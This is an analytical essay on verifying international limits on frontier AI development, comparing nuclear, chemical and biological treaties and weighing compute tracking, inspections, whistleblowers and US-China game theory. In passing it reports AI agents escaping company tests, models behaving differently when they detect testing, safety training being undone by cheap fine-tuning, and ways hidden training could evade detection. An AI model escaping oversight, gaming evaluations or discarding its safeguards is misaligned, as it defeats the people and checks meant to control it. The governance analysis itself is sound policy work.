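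AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, its supply chain. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict, compared with one to three companies at many steps in making advanced chips. Concentrated supply doesn't prevent smuggling, however. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months.

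Nuclear technology began as a state secret, and the US government owned all the country's fissile material until 1964. AI came out of private companies, and hundreds of millions of people already use it, which is why Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers the comparison with aviation. Private ownership doesn't rule out international inspection, however. Japan's nuclear power stations belong to private utilities, and the agency's inspectors visit them routinely because the Japanese government has agreed to inspections and requires the utilities to allow them. AI's wide use is a bigger problem for a body that controls what people do with finished models than for one that monitors the few companies training new ones.

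The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed everybody what nuclear weapons could do. Hatz reports that critics of an IAEA for AI often point to the lack of a comparable consensus on the dangers of AI. Belfield replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence, since they show whether a given model helps somebody build a weapon or attack a network. Producing that evidence is one of the more useful things the safety institutes could do for a future treaty. But even with agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, the NPT took 23 years, so evidence alone may not be enough.

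The agency offers benefits as well as inspections. Its statute requires it to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and Grossi writes that it now works with more than 100 countries to bring radiotherapy to people who lack it. These benefits helped persuade countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors. Poorer countries might accept an AI agency in return for computing power, since research cited by Gomes found that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that AI needs. Access to models would be less attractive, because anyone can already pay to use most of them or download a fairly good open one. It could become more valuable if developers keep their best models to themselves or share them only with selected partners.

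Sharing benefits can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The agency had no inspectors at the reactor. An AI agency that handed out computing power would need to know how people used it.

The comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The NPT aims to stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so it requires inspections in countries that don't have them. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to open. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, inspectors would check that countries such as Brazil and Kenya weren't training frontier models, but could inspect OpenAI and Anthropic only if the US government allowed it. That might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would have done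 nothing about the agents that escaped from American companies' tests in 2026.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 is a better precedent for the leading countries. Soviet inspectors moved to Utah and monitored the gates of a privately run rocket plant around the clock, while Americans did the same at a Soviet missile factory. The inspections involved no international agency, and the two governments accepted them because each got the same rights over the other.

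### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

AI companies worry that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Chemical companies had the same worry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, dealt with it fairly successfully. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects around 240 commercial plants in a normal year. The convention bans chemical weapons for every member and sorts the relevant chemicals into three lists. A company that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical must declare it. For phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.

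During an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant's staff can cover equipment, switch off screens and put away documents unrelated to the convention, as long as they find another way to show compliance. The inspectors' instruments can run software that recognises only chemicals relevant to the convention, so inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning how the plant makes its commercial pesticides. A similar approach should be possible for AI. For example, a test could run on the company's own computers and show the inspector only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

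The American chemical industry's trade association helped negotiators work out inspection procedures for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, and the association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. Congress still allowed the president to refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. If the United States ever joined a treaty on frontier AI, it would very likely ask for similar exceptions.

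The convention has other weaknesses. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, but in almost 30 years none has done so. The lists of chemicals also fell behind, and members did not add the Novichok nerve agents until 2019, the year after Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury. Using it was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. An AI treaty could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a list of specific tests that experts update.

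The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows the risk of a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. Belfield recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it to protect trade secrets. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed that year, and the convention still has no inspectors.

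The United States objected partly out of self-interest, but the objection had some merit. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material and a plant to make it, whereas a biological programme can start from a small vial, use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and destroy the evidence within hours. Because organisms copy themselves, a threshold quantity like the 8 kg used for plutonium would not be useful.

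Training a frontier model resembles chemical production because it takes a large, expensive site that inspectors could find and visit. A finished model is more like a virus, since it is small, easy to copy and useful for both good and bad purposes. This suggests that inspectors should concentrate on training and on the security of the weights, because they would have very little chance of finding every copy of a dangerous model once it had leaked.

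### Who wants an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has supported the idea of an international agency for AI for years. In May 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence might need something like an IAEA, with powers to inspect systems, require audits, and track computing power and energy use. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026 he told OpenAI's staff about three possible paths for AI: an international agency, a merger of the leading laboratories into a joint research body, and the victory of a single company that would "melt" its rivals' chips. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a summary by 龙, says that he favoured the agency and called victory by a single company terrible.

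Altman also told the staff that OpenAI must not give ground to its competitors. He may still be sincere, since a company can want a rule that binds everybody and also refuse to go first. But his support requires nothing of OpenAI until governments act.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution he wants to the IAEA when he and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in September 2026, Anews reported. The text is more cautious. It asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The IAEA does the verification itself, and its board must report violations. A body that only enabled verification and called meetings would be considerably weaker.

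The 22 original signatories included leaders of five of the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. Leaders of the other five members (the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea) were not among them, and neither was China's. More than 30 countries had backed the call by November (Regroup Playbook).

Its two sponsors don't quite agree on where the new body should sit. Stubb prefers an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Støre thinks the G7 and the G20 are more focused (both in DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls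 for independent oversight of AI risks*). Austria has offered Vienna, where the IAEA is based, as a seat for a UN body on AI (Life.ru).

Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also finds past experience encouraging. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now do the same for AI.

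Belfield describes how an agency like the IAEA could grow out of the AI safety institutes. The institutes would evaluate new models, develop the network's systems for sharing data and running joint tests, and agree on common standards through the AI summits. A new International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would serve the same role as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, allowing only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. Belfield also proposes stronger national regulation and a joint American-led project to train frontier models.

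The institutes have carried out the first of these steps and part of the second, but the third has gone badly. In Seoul, governments said they hoped to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the French summit of February 2025, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds. Belfield's plan also relies on American chip controls to make other countries comply, and he expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. The plan therefore gives chip importers a strong incentive to comply but gives the United States hardly any. Belfield says that building these institutions could take decades, a timescale that seems less reasonable now than it would have in 2024.

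Trager, who wants a standards body modelled on those in finance, currently sees little hope that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, because each believes it must outdo the other. Hatz found that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits, and that many researchers think it would be wrong to copy any single existing institution. Critics cite the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the difficulty of monitoring software. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows what would fail, and partly because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international control, which makes bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

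Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that verification would be practically impossible, because the most advanced work may be secret and the technology spreads quickly into large numbers of other systems. Baker, whose study of nuclear arms control is included in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if inspectors concentrate on the chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

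## Whether rules on development could be verified

Governments could probably detect a frontier-scale training run today, because it requires a very large data centre. Finding out what a known data centre is computing is much harder, and nobody has a reliable way to find small hidden ones. The argument's fourth premise, that someone can verify compliance during development, is therefore only partly true. Much of the verification would also fall to export officials, energy regulators and intelligence agencies rather than to safety institutes.

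### Three separate checks

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building anything more powerful. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to set this limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and stronger models get lower scores.

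Governments might forbid anyone from training a model to a perplexity below 5 without approved monitoring. An inspector would then have to measure the perplexity of the model a company hands over, confirm that the company trained it as declared, and make sure that the company wasn't secretly training a stronger one.

The institutes are well equipped to measure a finished model. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be easier to test than most properties. The tester needs only text the model hasn't seen and the probabilities the model assigns to it, so the result hardly depends on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. But fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting text, so the rule would have to specify the stage of training at which to measure. Tests of behaviour would still be less reliable because models may recognise that they are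 being tested and act differently.

The institutes are only partly equipped to check a declared training run. Some of their staff can interpret training records, but they see them only when a company agrees, and the records are the company's own account of what it did.

The institutes can do very little about undeclared training runs, because other bodies hold the information that could help reveal them. Utilities know where electricity goes, the US Commerce Department's export office licenses chip sales abroad, and intelligence agencies have satellites. Britain's AISI could get some of this information from the country's security agencies, but it has no legal right to enter a data centre.

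*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates declared from undeclared uses of compute. It points out that a cheat would choose whichever check is easiest to pass, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Better tests of finished models would therefore add little to a rule on development if nobody looked for undeclared models.

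Researchers have proposed many methods, and most fall into eight groups.

| Method | What it could reveal | Cost to secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Planned runs, test results, incidents | Low if confidential | Partly in use |
| Chip registers | Who owns large numbers of chips | Low | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres, but not their use | Low | Works above about 10 megawatts |
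| Data-centre inspection | How many chips there are and whether they are running | Moderate | Needs consent more than new technology |
| Re-running samples of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | High without a secure site | Unsolved technical problems |
| Checks built into hardware | What the chips compute | Low if the hardware is secure | Needs much more research |
| Resident examiners | Internal tests, decisions and uses | High | Common in banking, just starting in AI |
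| Protected whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Depends on who receives the report | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

### Why a large training run is hard to miss

A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. This assumes that each chip delivers an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100.

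Those chips would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. At about one kilowatt each, they would draw about 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, so the site needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite pictures. The chip seller, the electricity company and probably a bank would also know about the site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how quickly these signs disappear as a facility gets smaller. The figure of one kilowatt per chip comes from that paper, and the table combines its findings with the arithmetic above.

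| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the size of the building |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10^23 | 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open study, in which software classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed the few smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

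The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore close to the smallest month-long run that satellites could reliably detect. Some proposed treaties go much lower. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set thresholds. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it from 10^22, while two others would allow licensed training up to 10^27. The higher limits would be far easier to verify but would permit much more powerful models.

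A satellite picture also doesn't show what a data centre is for. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Cryptocurrency mines and aluminium smelters also draw large, steady loads. A register of chips would narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total.

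Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips could carry out ten simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. Existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, but a treaty between rivals seems to need the opposite emphasis.

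A register that tracked every new chip from the factory would at least stop the gap from growing. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips. Some smuggling would continue. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million smuggling network that Gomes describes would have moved about 5,000 chips, one-twentieth of the number in the example.

### Why the signal is getting weaker

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, the 10^26 run would shrink to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations after four years. Around 1,200 chips could finish it in a month, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Developers are also getting better at spreading one run over several sites, which makes each site harder to notice.

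The leading companies' training runs would probably still be easy to detect, because they usually use efficiency gains to train larger models. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 operations was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts. Verification by compute should therefore work quite well for a rule that applies to whoever is at the frontier. It would work badly for a permanent ban on a particular dangerous ability, since more organisations could reach that ability each year with less equipment. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more sites.

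Compute used after the main training run poses a different problem, because from outside it may be hard to tell apart from ordinary use of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and the developer adjusts it towards whatever worked. Most of that computing consists of running the model, as it does when the model answers customers, so electricity use may look much the same. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 operations for this stage, but an inspector would need to see inside the data centre to apply it.

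Some important changes to a model take almost no compute. In a 2023 experiment that Gomes cites, researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. That model is now very old, but retraining on that scale would still fall below any compute threshold. Rules about a model's safeguards would have to rely on testing the model and securing its weights.

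### Finding out what known chips are doing

The big American developers operate their data centres openly, and several advertise them. Inspectors would mostly need to find out what the companies do inside them, starting from the companies' own declarations.

Belfield suggests first requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, then to submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually to wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. Europe already has a milder rule, under which a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) wants companies to report confidentially every quarter on how far AI is automating their own research, and to report major changes within four business days.

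Declarations require few resources, and making a false one can be an offence in itself, which is easier to prove than a complicated breach of safety rules. But Brundage et al. (2026) point out that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

An inspector could begin by checking whether a company's declared uses add up to what its chips could have done. At the rate in the example, a site with 150,000 chips can perform about 4.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the company reports 1 × 10^26 for a training run and 3 × 10^26 for serving customers, the remaining 0.7 × 10^26 needs an explanation. Some of it will be idle time and breakdowns. Measurement error makes this check difficult, as it does in nuclear material accounting. An error of 5 percent at this one site is about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU's threshold.

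Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly optimistic about verification in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count chips, look at how they are connected and stay on site. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, an agreement could require the company to switch them off, and inspectors could check that they stay off. Switching chips off reveals hardly any secrets, but it is expensive. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost their owner nearly $5 million a day.

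Re-running samples of training would give much stronger evidence about a declared run. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could pick one of these copies at random, repeat the training from there with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two won't match exactly, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, but a large difference would suggest that the declaration was false.

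If a run has 1,000 intervals and the company lied about 50 of them, re-running 60 at random gives about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If it lied about only one, the chance is 6 percent. Sampling can therefore show that the company reported most of a run honestly, but can't guarantee that it reported all of it honestly. Similarly, Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule that covers 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers every item.

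The cost would be a problem for an institute. Sixty intervals are 6 percent of the run, or 6 × 10^24 operations, which would take 5,000 chips about 35 days. Buying those chips would cost around $150 million, nearly twice AISI's annual budget. The institute could use the company's own machines, but it would have to trust them. It would also need the model, the data and the code, which are the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the analysis in small computing clusters that both sides can secure and examine, and releasing only the result.

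Hardware could eventually check continuously whether developers follow the rules. A chip could keep a protected record of the programs it runs, or a separate device could read the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the developer declared. Simpler sensors could measure power use. Devices outside the chip are attractive because companies could add some of them to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expect that people could get around all these systems until researchers make substantial progress.

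Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. China wouldn't trust a record from an American-designed chip unless its engineers could examine the design, and the US government would worry about what else they might learn. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses mutual checking of hardware and code as a separate topic.

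In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers went further and proposed a "hardwired pause". Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last ten years and that the new chips could even block unapproved models.

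The proposal would spare inspectors from having to work out what each new chip was doing. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the same group, argues that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years, and that someone would have to disguise what the chips were doing the whole time. But the world already has millions of chips that can train models, and governments would have to watch them until they wore out or their owners scrapped them. The proposal would also end most frontier training, which is far more than most governments that want verification have asked for.

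### Examiners and whistleblowers

According to Common Dreams, Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Someone working on site could confirm this quite easily, but satellite images and electricity bills could not, because the company would use its chips for other work during the delay.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government does at the country's largest banks and nuclear plants. It also points to the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch production. According to Regroup Playbook, AI companies have begun to give some independent evaluators staff-level access.

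Examiners could see which tests a company ran, what its engineers worried about and whether managers overruled them. They are probably the best available check on internal use of a model, and the institutes could supply people who have the right skills. Their access would greatly reduce secrecy, though, and a foreign government's examiner would be much less welcome than a domestic one. Examiners can also become too friendly with the people they watch. To prevent this, the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors to a different plant after several years.

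Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company hides from its examiners. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to being ready, since they need no new technology, but they don't know how well such programmes would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent with ten people, 64 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 200. Large training runs need many people, which makes a report more likely. In a secret state programme, where talking could mean prison, each person's chance of reporting may be close to zero.

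Some American states have begun to legislate. In *United States*, a survey of new rules for developers, Tam notes that Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks. Wiblin sees signs that protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reports to Congress could attract enough votes to override a presidential veto. Under an international rule, employees would also need a safe way to report to an international body. An American engineer who told the Japanese institute about a secret training run might have no protection under American law and could be sued for revealing trade secrets.

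### Whether development can be audited

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly defend international limits on development in two linked articles. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) claims that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that "can be verified, reported, and independently audited".

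Several laws already require developers to report on their work, which is good evidence that they can. Independent audits are nearly as advanced. Tam notes that Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and a competent auditor with access to staff and records could tell whether a company assessed a model's risks before training it. Verification between rival governments is much less advanced, because the Chinese government may not accept an auditor that Illinois accepts. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem out of their analysis, along with the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection.

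Koonin is more sceptical. A working paper Koonin wrote for the Hoover Institution describes verification as one of three hard constraints on any system of AI governance, and Koonin thinks rules that ignore these constraints can do more harm than good. This is a fair warning about rules that honest companies would obey and others could break unnoticed, but it applies more to some rules than others. Inspectors could check whether companies declared every training run above 10^26 operations and admitted examiners to it, but they could not check a worldwide ban on training models that help people make biological weapons, because a small, specialised model might be enough to provide that help.

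The more a government could gain by cheating, the more likely detection has to be to deter it. If it would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, a detection chance above 50 percent should deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90 percent. Washington and Beijing both tend to describe leadership in AI as decisive, which suggests they would want a chance closer to 90 percent. Satellites, chip records and intelligence might together provide that for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, but probably not for runs of 10^24.

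The safety institutes could help most by testing the methods before anybody has to rely on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that institutes fund some of the research and join pilot programmes with companies, and that NIST hold a contest to find weaknesses in proposed systems. In a small first pilot, a company could supply the saved copies, data and code from an old model trained with 10^23 operations. Using 100 chips, an institute could repeat 6 percent of the training in under two days, for less than $10,000 in rented computing. Two institutes could do this separately and publish how closely their results matched the company's records.

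## Whether the United States, China and other states would take part

At the end of 2026, neither the United States nor China seems ready to accept binding limits on frontier AI, and verification is useful only to governments that have agreed on something to verify. Both countries say that humans should stay in control of frontier AI, and they have begun to discuss its risks with each other outside the network. Most of the pressure for international rules comes from countries that don't build the strongest models, and those countries haven't agreed on whether to start with a small group or with the whole United Nations.

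### Why both countries might race when neither wants to

Suppose each country can either restrain its developers, for example by making them wait until their safeguards are ready, or let them race. The table gives invented scores for the four possible outcomes. The American score comes first, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
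| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 3 points to each, to a race, which is worth 1. But whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

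Verification can make cheating the worse choice. Suppose a country that catches the other cheating starts racing too, so both end up with 1 point. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, cheating yields an average of 2.5 points, less than the 3 points for keeping the agreement. At 90 percent, it yields only 1.3. The honest country also loses less, because it usually finds out in time to respond.

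A scare could also help if it convinced both governments that a race might end with a model nobody controls. If they judged that this danger takes 2 points off both scores whenever either country races, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 2 points instead of 4, so restraint would be better. If only Beijing were frightened, Washington would still value racing alone at 4 points.

Even then, a country that expects its rival to race will race too. The last column of the next table shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for it to be worthwhile for the country to do the same.

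| Situation | Racing while the other restrains | Both restrain | Chance of the other's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification or scare | 4 | 3 | Restraint never pays |
| 50% chance of detection | 2.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 90% chance of detection | 1.3 | 3 | About 6% |
| Shared scare, no verification | 2 | 3 | 50% |

Reciprocity works by splitting one big decision into many small ones. Each country might delay its largest training runs for three months, check whether the other did the same, and extend the delay only if it had. If cheating gains a country one point in the first round and loses it two in every later round, restraint is the better choice as long as each country sees at least a one-in-three chance of another round after each one. But if a three-month lead could decide the whole contest, there may not be another round.

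Detection has to be better when the prize for winning is bigger. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Anyone who believes that would give racing alone far more than 4 points. Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is rational for both countries therefore holds only under certain assumptions, and the two governments may not accept them.

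The tables also treat each country as a single actor with fixed preferences. But some American companies and members of Congress want limits that the president doesn't, so an election could change the American scores.

### What Washington wants

Trump has given little sign of being scared of AI. Before he met Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he had earlier called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" (DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*). He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

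Trump sounded more flexible after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November. He said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but he ruled out rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). On those terms, he might accept a duty to test models and report incidents, but probably not a duty to stop training, because investors value the leading companies on the expectation that they will keep building stronger models.

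Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has given the most developed argument for keeping the American lead in AI. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He has a point about defence, since a stronger model can find security holes before attackers do. But he was wrong to blame only Chinese models, because agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations in July 2026. A bigger American lead would not have prevented those attacks.

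The administration prefers voluntary measures internationally as well as at home. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the 40 members of a new UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only write reports. Since the administration objected even to an advisory panel, it is unlikely to ratify a treaty that involves inspectors.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international rules. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, proposed in October that China and the United States discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). China's binding domestic rules generally require companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the Chinese public, though many of the checks concern political content rather than dangerous abilities.

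China's own safety bodies include the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In February 2025, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Because the association is a coalition, a foreign institute seeking to run a joint test would first have to work out which member to approach.

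Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) recommended a system centred on the UN and criticised export controls for leaving less room for cooperation. It listed the network of safety institutes, without hostility, among existing efforts to govern AI. The study isn't government policy, but it suggests that Chinese experts could work with the network's methods even if their government never joined.

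China's government does not support the slowdown that Amodei called for. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). But Guo was answering a question about Amodei's whole essay, which also asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It is hard to tell how China would respond to a proposal that slowed both countries equally. As the weaker side, it might worry that an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. But it has fewer advanced chips, so a limit on very large training runs might restrict it less than the United States.

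Some evidence suggests that a scare can make Beijing more willing to discuss AI risks. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials at first suspected that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos were American hype or a pretext for denying them access. They later began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese networks exposed, which gave them a reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication. The same fear also gives China a reason to build an equally strong model, so a scare can either slow a race or speed it up.

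### China's new organisation

China has gone further than the network's members in one respect, founding an international organisation by treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which now has 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to a November report by Xinhua's Chinese service, and Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru).

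According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organization is meant to narrow the gap in access to the technology, coordinate its members' rules and technical standards, and address risks. Members pay annual contributions. The council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting, with two-thirds of the members present. If all 38 founders ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could carry a decision.

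WAICO therefore has a treaty, a budget, a secretariat and voting rules, all of which the safety institutes' network lacks. But it has no permanent independent body of technical experts and no compulsory way to settle disputes, as the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik (2026) pointed out in the newspaper *Kommersant*. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in principle issue binding rules without a further treaty. Even then, the rules wouldn't apply to American developers, and a member accused of breaking them could limit its response to talks.

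No G7 country has joined WAICO, the China-led AI body. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) warns that, with two separate systems, one bloc could reject an audit or certificate from the other. But several governments are keeping ties to both blocs. Brazil, a founding member of WAICO, is drafting an AI law similar to Europe's. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to the safety institutes' network. In the summer, Singapore, another network member, was considering an invitation to join WAICO.

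Working with both sides may become harder. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries that join both could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning is only a draft, but a Kenyan official who hoped to bring the two sides' testers together would have to take it seriously.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

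The two governments have also begun to discuss AI directly with each other. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said they would set up a protocol on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). In September they established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both steps (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

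On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He described the incident channel as a way for them to alert each other directly, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices would overlap with the network's work, but so far it is only an expectation.

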